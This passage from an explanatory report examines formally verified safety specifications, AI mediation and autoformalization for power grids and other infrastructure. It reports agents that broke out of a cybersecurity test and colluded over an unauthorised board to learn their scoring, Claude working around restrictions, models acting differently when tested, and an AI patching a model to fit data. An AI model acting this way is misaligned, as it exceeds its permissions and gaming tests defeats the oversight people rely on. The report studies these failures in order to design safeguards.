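A proof about a grid is worth little if the real grid behaves differently. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a probability e of being wrong at each step, a plan that is provably safe in the model will be safe in reality for n steps with a probability of at least

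(1 − e)ⁿ.

This formula shows how demanding the approach is. Suppose an AI makes a decision every five minutes and e is 1 in 100,000. The guarantee is about 99.7% for one day, but only about 35% for a year, which has 105,120 decisions. To guarantee 99% for a year, e would have to be about 1 in 10 million, and it is hard to see how anyone could show that from experience. The true chance of safety could be much higher, since a wrong model does not always lead to harm, but the proof would not establish that.

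People's behaviour is especially hard to predict, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model should allow a range of possible human actions and the verifier should check them all. This is safer than assuming, as the designers of TCAS did, that everyone follows instructions. But if the model allows grid staff to do anything at all, no plan will pass and the AI will be useless.

Their best reply is that any approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Grid planners already use models to decide what to build, and an operator who rejects a formal model still relies on an informal one. But the Iberian blackout had many interacting causes, so an operator should begin with decisions whose effects are local and easy to reverse, such as charging one battery.

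#### Nobody can define harm

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that "harm" is vague and that people will disagree about borderline cases. They expect the problem to be worst for general-purpose assistants, because whether a chatbot's advice is harmful can depend on almost anything about the person who receives it. Engineers already write safety specifications for narrower systems, such as rules that keep a robot from hitting things.

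Another reply is that a specification can set conditions strict enough to rule out the worst outcomes without defining everything people care about. Those conditions may also rule out some harmless actions. Dalrymple's 2022 draft makes a similar argument, comparing specifications to laws, which have reduced bad behaviour by defining it increasingly precisely.

The procedure works reasonably well for electricity, because engineers can measure voltage, frequency and lost supply, but less well for fairness. An AI could keep total power cuts very low by always cutting off the same poor district, and the parties would have to decide whether that counts as a harm. A veto like the one Dong and colleagues propose could at least force them to discuss it.

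#### The AI may follow the letter and miss the point

Once people use a measure as a target, it often stops being a good measure, an effect known as Goodhart's law. If the specification counts only customers who lose power, an AI might avoid disconnecting anyone by letting the voltage fall so low that motors overheat. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a specification may have to be very accurate to keep an AI that is good at planning from exploiting its errors.

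Part of their answer is that a safety specification should be possible to satisfy completely, so that the AI has no reason to push the measure further. This reduces the pressure but does not remove it. The battery's AI gains nothing by reducing the extra risk from 5 in a million to 4, but it can earn more money by using the whole allowance of 10. It will therefore tend to choose plans near the limit, where a small error in the world model matters most.

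Events in 2026 made this objection more serious. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation group METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated through an unauthorised message board. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the test was scored. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported that its AI, Claude, had taken unintended actions on real websites. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

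These agents had no formally verified gatekeeper, so the incidents do not show that one would fail, but they are a good reason not to rely on an AI's willingness to obey. Kumar and Jha's design principle is that a specification should assume that the AI or an outsider may try to violate it, and that separate software should block any forbidden action. However, a gatekeeper can check only the routes it was built to cover. The isolation of OpenAI's agents was a false environment assumption, so a proof that relied on it would not have prevented the attack.

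An operator could reduce this danger by giving the AI few ways to act. An AI that can only send a charging rate to one battery, through a device that rejects any number outside a fixed range, has far fewer workarounds than one with internet access and a general-purpose computer. Ammann also describes systems in which a monitor checks for signs that the world model is wrong and a simpler backup controller can take over. The backup needs its own agreed specification because it will run the system when conditions are worst.

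### Two precedents that already work

Competing drone companies already let a shared program test whether their software follows an agreed rule. Several companies provide traffic services that check drone flight plans for conflicts, and the consensus standard ASTM F3548 defines how those services exchange plans. Before a service can register a flight, it must show a shared directory that it has the current version of every plan that overlaps with that flight. This prevents two services from unknowingly reserving the same airspace.

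InterUSS, an open-source project, publishes automated tests for this standard. A test might send one service a request to plan a flight through a block of airspace from 10:00 to 10:10, then send a rival service a request to plan another flight of equal priority through the same block at 10:05. The rival should reject the request, and the test checks both its response and whether it has shared a conflicting plan with other services. Nobody has to reveal any code, and the test works the same way whether a person, an ordinary program or an AI produced the plan.

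The services have a strong reason to take part, because each one needs accurate plans from its rivals. AI systems that trade power or control equipment on the same grid would be in a similar position. However, an AI could behave differently when it recognises a test, as models did in evaluations cited by Kumar and Jha. An operator should therefore run the same checks on a sample of real decisions, in a form that the AI cannot easily distinguish from normal work.

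The FDA has a way to deal with AI that changes after approval. Under a law passed in December 2022, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application for a medical device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their possible benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

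A grid operator could use the same idea for the battery. The parties might allow the developer to retrain the AI every month if each new version stays within the limit on extra risk when tested on an agreed set of past and simulated days. The developer would need new approval before connecting a second battery or changing the definition of harm. This would be much faster than the revisions to TCAS, some of which took more than a decade. But the parties would have most of their arguments at the start, when they have the least experience with the system, so the first plan should be narrow and have an expiry date.

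FDA change plans are agreements between a company and a regulator, and patients do not vote on them. For AI systems that run infrastructure, the people who bear the risk should help choose the test cases and pass marks, and they should see the test results after each update.

### The rules in late 2026

No major regulator requires a proof of the kind Dalrymple proposed before AI can help run infrastructure. The European Union's AI Act, which has the most general rules, classifies AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water, or in managing road traffic or critical digital infrastructure. Companies will have to manage the risks of these systems, keep records and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 (National Law Review,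 *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

The Act calls for an "appropriate" level of accuracy but does not set a number. European committees will have to supply much of the detail in technical standards, which is the same kind of work that the drafters of the "well clear" rule for drones did.

In aviation, the Act leaves most requirements to the EU's aviation rules, and EASA proposed detailed guidance on trustworthy AI in November 2025. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety favours starting with lower-risk uses and distinguishes AI that stops learning before it enters service from AI that keeps learning in operation. AI that has stopped learning fits existing certification much better because inspectors can test the version that will fly.

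On the North American grid, NERC's reliability standards apply to the companies that own and operate the equipment, whatever software they use. A utility that lets an AI schedule its generators is still responsible for keeping the network within its limits, so it has good reason to be careful. But the standards were written for decisions that people make with the help of software, and they do not specify how a utility can show that an AI will stay within those limits in untested situations.

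## Using AI to gather views and draft specifications

NERC would have to write a new rule before a utility could prove that its AI stays within the grid's limits. AI could help write the rule, and perhaps help people agree on the text. Researchers have good evidence that AI can turn written rules into logic and find wording that a divided group will accept, but they have hardly tested it on companies that stand to lose money.

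### Finding a statement that a group will accept

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments with 5,734 people in the UK that tested Google DeepMind's AI mediator, the "Habermas Machine". In a typical session, five people each spent five minutes privately writing an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements. Another predicted how each person would rank them, and the system combined the predicted rankings like votes. The participants then ranked some of the drafts themselves, wrote criticisms of the winner, and ranked a set of revised versions.

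To compare the AI with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly picked one member of each to act as mediator. These mediators received some training and a bonus for winning statements. The other members preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time, a modest lead over amateur mediators. The AI's statements were longer, but participants still agreed with them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Participants also preferred statements revised in response to criticism over the originals in about two-thirds of comparisons.

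The groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the percentage on one side of a question minus the percentage on the other, so a group split three to two scores 20 and a group split four to one scores 60. The average rose by about eight points, but did not change in groups whose members only read each other's opinions. Views also moved closer together when a human mediator's statement won, so the private mediation may matter more than the AI. A standards committee could try private mediation with a human mediator.

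The AI does not check facts, and *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the AI assumes participants are already well informed. If every participant wrongly believes a power line can carry 130 MW, the AI may produce a clear, popular, but false statement.

Popular wording can also be too vague to check. NERC, for example, set aside the definition of ride-through that had won its straw poll because the wording was unclear. An AI trained to maximise agreement might well have recommended that definition. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites the researcher Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation.

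### Asking the public to write rules for AI

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked 1,002 US adults what rules a chatbot should follow. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe how participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. Moderators cut the list to 275, removing duplicates and anything they thought a chatbot's rules could not achieve, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". Software then sorted the participants into two groups according to how they had voted, and gave each statement a score:

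score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees.

Suppose group A is twice as large as group B. If 98% of A and 70% of B agree with a statement, it has 89% support overall but scores 0.69. A statement that 86% of each group agrees with scores 0.74. The researchers' cut-off was about 0.72, so only the second statement would pass, although fewer people support it. This protects a minority, as long as the software identifies it as a group.

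The researchers set the cut-off so that the public's rules would contain 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own. About half of the ideas overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on making answers accessible to people with disabilities. An experimental model trained on it showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's rules, and did about as well on maths and language tests. But Huang and colleagues did not directly measure whether either model followed its rules. They also left the model to settle conflicts between rules, and such conflicts are most of what the parties argue about on a power grid.

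OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four possible answers to each sample request. A model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, the company's written rules for how its AI should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Researchers and AI turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI chose which to adopt in an internal review. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI changed its guidance on political content. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

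Unlike companies voting on a NERC standard, participants in these exercises could not block anything, so the drafters had less reason to respond to them. The current rules for Anthropic's models also come mainly from the company. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) credits Anthropic's staff, several Claude models and external reviewers.

### When the participants have something to lose

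Nobody in these studies would have had to replace an inverter or pay for a power cut because of the result. Tessler and colleagues suggest using their mediator for contract negotiations, but say participants must be prepared to contribute in good faith. A company facing a large bill may exaggerate its costs, and its representative may lack the authority to change position, however persuasive the group statement is.

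Private mediation could still help here. In the ride-through dispute, owners complained that manufacturers might treat design data as trade secrets. A mediator could collect the data from each manufacturer and publish only the total capacity that would fail each limit. But the manufacturers would have to trust whoever ran the system, and someone would need to check the figures they supplied.

An easy first test would be to give an AI mediator the comments on the first draft of a NERC standard and compare its proposal with the text that eventually passed. The standard should be recent enough that the AI could not have learned the outcome in training.

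AI can also read far more background material than a committee can. In *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026) recommend using it to summarise policies and logs and suggest topics for discussion. They warn that learning about unwritten knowledge, such as informal workarounds and time pressure, typically requires talking to people. The nurse who knows how often the incubator door is open may never have written it down, and she has limited time for consultations. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that AI speeds up the mediator's work, but participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops.

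### Three parties choose a risk limit

Once the parties have made their preferences clear, somebody has to combine them. In the earlier example of the town whose battery an AI controls, a grid operator, a generator and a consumer group must choose how much extra risk of a power cut the AI may cause. The table shows invented annual gains for each party, in thousands of dollars, compared with not using the AI. Each figure includes what the party thinks the extra risk would cost it.

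| Limit, per million | Operator | Generator | Consumers | Total | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 11 | 24 |
| 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 16 | 150 |
| 10 | 7 | 9 | 2 | 18 | 126 |
| 20 | 3 | 16 | 1 | 20 | 48 |

The bargaining solver that Dalrymple sketched in 2022 would look for a plan that can't be improved for one party without hurting another. All four limits pass that test, so the parties need a further rule to choose between them.

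The Nash bargaining solution multiplies the parties' gains under each option and selects the option with the largest product, which here is a limit of 5. An option that leaves one party with almost nothing has a small product, so the rule favours balanced deals. Adding the gains instead would select 20, because the generator's profit outweighs everyone else's losses. If the parties voted on each pair of limits, 10 would win, since two of the three prefer it to each alternative.

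Each method also gives somebody a reason to lie. Under the total, the consumer group could claim that the limit of 2 is worth 16 to it instead of 6, which would raise that limit's total to 21 and make it win. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) similarly says that a system that weighs the strength of people's preferences may reward those who overstate them.

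A party can't change the Nash rule's choice by exaggerating all its gains in the same proportion. If the generator multiplies its figures by ten, every product rises tenfold and the limit of 5 still wins. But if the generator claimed that the limit of 5 was worth only 4 to it, the product for that limit would fall to 120. The rule would then choose the limit of 10, and the generator would really gain 9 instead of 5. The consumer group could respond by reporting less than its true gain from the limit of 10, and the parties would soon be competing to understate their gains.

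Parties can also manipulate rankings, though less easily. If the consumer group dishonestly ranks 20 above 10, then 20 beats 10, 10 beats 5, and 5 beats 20, so no limit beats all the others. If the parties then drew one of the four limits at random, the consumer group would gain 3.5 on average, compared with 2 if it voted honestly. Taking the median of the parties' preferred limits, which is also 10 here, would avoid this.

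The Nash rule also depends on what happens if the parties fail to agree. Suppose the generator has another contract that would earn it 4 without the AI. Its gain over that fallback is 1 at the limit of 5, 5 at the limit of 10 and 12 at the limit of 20. The products become 30, 70 and 36, so the rule selects the limit of 10. The generator does better because its fallback has improved, even though its preferences are the same. A regulator that decides what happens after a deadlock therefore influences the bargain even if it takes no part in the negotiation.

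Payments between the parties could make the loosest limit attractive to everyone. At a limit of 20, the generator could pay the operator 4 and the consumers 5. The operator and the generator would then each have 7 and the consumers 6, which is better for all three than the limit of 5. This works only if the consumer group's figures include everyone who might lose power, such as a hospital that is not a member.

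For a single number, the median is probably the best choice, because exaggerating doesn't move it. The Nash rule is more useful when parties trade several issues at once, if an auditor can check their costs. AI can calculate any of these results in seconds, but it can't decide which rule is fair.

### From English to logic

Engineers were making requirements easier to formalise before language models became good at it. NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) asks them to write in a restricted form of English called FRETISH. *Plenty to FRET About* (2026) lists its fields, which include the mode in which a rule applies, the condition that triggers it, the component responsible, the timing and the required response. A rule for the battery might be:

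"In automatic mode, when a line fails, the controller shall, within 2 seconds, discharge the battery."

FRET translates each rule into temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must happen and when. A natural translation of this rule requires the battery to be discharging at some moment in the two seconds after any line failure in automatic mode. A battery that discharges for a tenth of a second and then stops would meet this requirement. Whoever wrote the rule probably meant that the battery should start discharging within two seconds and continue until a generator takes over.

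FRET has a simulator and explains each rule in words and diagrams to help authors notice such problems, according to *Monitoring ROS2* (2022). Engineers and formal methods specialists used FRET together on an aircraft engine controller. *A Methodology for Developing a Verifiable Aircraft Engine Controller from Formal Requirements* (2021) reports that neither group found it hard to learn.

FRET can check whether any system could satisfy a set of rules. It also lets users file a detailed rule under a broader one, but *Plenty to FRET About* explains that this is only for organisation. An engineer could file the battery rule under "the town keeps its electricity" without anyone having shown that meeting the battery rule would ensure this.

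People can now use language models to translate ordinary English into logic, a task called autoformalization. The models seem to do better when they translate into FRETISH first. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) describes a project in which this step significantly improved accuracy over direct translation, and cites other research in which structured intermediate forms raised correctness by 18 to 43%. The FRETISH version also helps in negotiations because people who can't read logic can still object to it.

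Ambiguity remains a problem, and *A Short Survey on Formalising Software Requirements using Large Language Models* (2025) lists it as a research priority, along with verifying translations and adapting them to specialised fields. The tool NL2Spec shows users the reasoning behind its translation so that they can correct it, according to *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026).

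AI is good at spotting ambiguities before anyone writes code. In Abu Nassar and Farchi's *Enhancing Formal Software Specification with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a researcher at IBM specified a simulation of how knowledge spreads through an organisation. The AI flagged that a formula divided by zero at the start, and that the text did not make clear whether new links between people would last. It recommended making the links permanent, but the researcher decided they should disappear after each round.

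Reviewing the specification first took about a sixth as long as correcting the program after each run. That comparison probably overstates the time saved, because the researcher had already built the same simulation once. The AI also sometimes left out parts of specifications longer than a few pages, which is a serious problem for anyone drafting a standard.

### Specifications written from existing software

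An AI system called Specula goes further and writes specifications without human help. In *Specula*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026) used it on 48 open-source systems, including databases and the software that runs network switches. It reads each system's code and writes a mathematical model of how the system behaves, along with rules the system should never break. A model checker then searches for ways to break those rules.

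Specula found 249 bugs, 207 of them new. The researchers reported 89 to developers, who had confirmed 68. Checking the median system took 3.7 hours and cost $57. The same researchers had previously spent months writing such specifications by hand.

Specula had to repair its first-draft models for all 48 systems and its first-draft rules for 36. On five systems, the researchers compared it with the same AI working without Specula's checks. Both wrote notation without errors, but the plain AI's models scored only 70% for matching the code, and it found 2 bugs to Specula's 62. The software accepting a formula is therefore not enough reason for a committee to trust it.

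One mistake by Specula's AI is especially relevant to anyone checking a translation. Specula tests its models by replaying recordings of the real system. When a model of the Kudu database failed to reproduce a recording, the AI changed the model so that a server could always overwrite the end of its log. The model then reproduced the recording, but it also allowed a delayed message to delete data that the system had already guaranteed to keep. Specula caught the error by also checking the model against a rule that servers must never hold conflicting versions of such data.

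Specula's rules come mostly from what developers have already done. About 87% of the rules cited code or comments as evidence, and 20% cited documentation or published literature. For example, the database MongoDB can report data as saved once most of its servers hold it in memory, before they write it to disk. Specula found that the developers had chosen this to make the database faster, and wrote a weaker rule to match. This was right for finding bugs, but a bank using the database might want the stronger rule, which requires the data to be on disk first. Anyone who used this method on a grid operator's software would learn how the operator runs the grid, but not what its customers would accept.

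### Testing a translation in both directions

A committee can adapt Specula's two-way check by collecting two sets of example behaviours before anyone writes a formula. The first set should be acceptable to all parties, and the second should clearly break the rule. A faithful translation must accept the first set and reject the second.

The formula should be tested against both sets, because it could accept every good example by allowing the battery to do anything, or reject every bad one by requiring something no battery could do. The bad examples should include the battery that discharges for a tenth of a second, which would expose the faulty translation above. Some examples should stay hidden from the AI until it has finished, because otherwise it may adjust the formula to fit them.

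The committee could also ask two AI systems to independently translate the same sentence into a formula, then have a computer look for a case that one formula accepts and the other rejects. For the FDA's infusion pump rule, which used "and" where it meant "or", the computer might find the case of a pump that clears its settings without resetting and never asks for confirmation. A nurse could say immediately whether that is acceptable. Even if the formulas agree, both systems may have made the same mistake, so people should also review the hidden examples.

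### When proofs become cheap

AI now produces very large machine-checked proofs, some far too long for a person to read. This removes much of the labour that made formal proof impractical for most standards. The proof for ACAS X took people hundreds of hours. If AI can do similar work with little human labour, a committee could ask for a proof of every draft and see which guarantees fail when somebody changes a limit.

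The bottleneck is then agreement on what to prove and what to assume. Readers can skip most of a machine-checked proof, but they must understand the statement it proves and the assumptions it relies on.

Contradictory assumptions also become more dangerous with AI. Suppose one party assumes that the line can always carry 100 MW, and another assumes that it can carry only 90 MW on hot days. If the model includes a hot day, an AI looking for the easiest proof could use the contradiction to "prove" that the town never loses power. The committee should ask for at least one realistic situation that satisfies every assumption, and check it by hand.

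### Which delays could AI have shortened?

Tessler, Evans and colleagues give the example of the US system for allocating donated kidneys. Patients, doctors and advocates took 20 years to agree on a new formula, which most of them praised. If most of that time was spent collecting comments and redrafting, AI could make such processes much faster, but the cases in grids, aviation and medicine suggest that it would speed them up less than that.

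| Case | What took the time | Could AI have saved much of it? |
|---|---|---|
| Footnote on cutting off customers | Over six years of argument about who should decide and how much to allow | Very little |
| Ride-through for solar and wind plants | Three failed ballots over cost and missing data | Some, by analysing data sooner |
| Reporting sudden losses of solar and wind power | Nearly two years between early comments and the next draft put to a vote | Possibly most, if writing caused the delay |
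| TCAS II specification | Working backwards from 300 pages of pseudocode | Much of the drafting, but not recovering lost reasons |
| TCAS reversal fault | Four years to reconvene a committee, four of committee work, seven to regulate and install | Part of the committee work |
| Aircraft position messages | Long proofs that people built by hand | Probably most of the proof work |
| Infusion pump reference | Manufacturers had no reason to adopt it | None |

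Even if AI had eliminated the four years the committee spent on the TCAS reversal fault, the fix would still have taken more than eleven years to reach every airliner in Europe.

The footnote is the clearest case of a conflict of interest, since anyone could have drafted a version with a limit in an afternoon.

AI can therefore help many more people comment on many more rules, but it doesn't give them more reason to agree. AI might slow some projects, because each company could use it to search every draft for clauses that hurt the company and to write long objections. But some of those objections would be valuable. If owners had used AI to check the ride-through drafts against their own designs, they might have raised the overheating problem on direct-current lines before the final vote.
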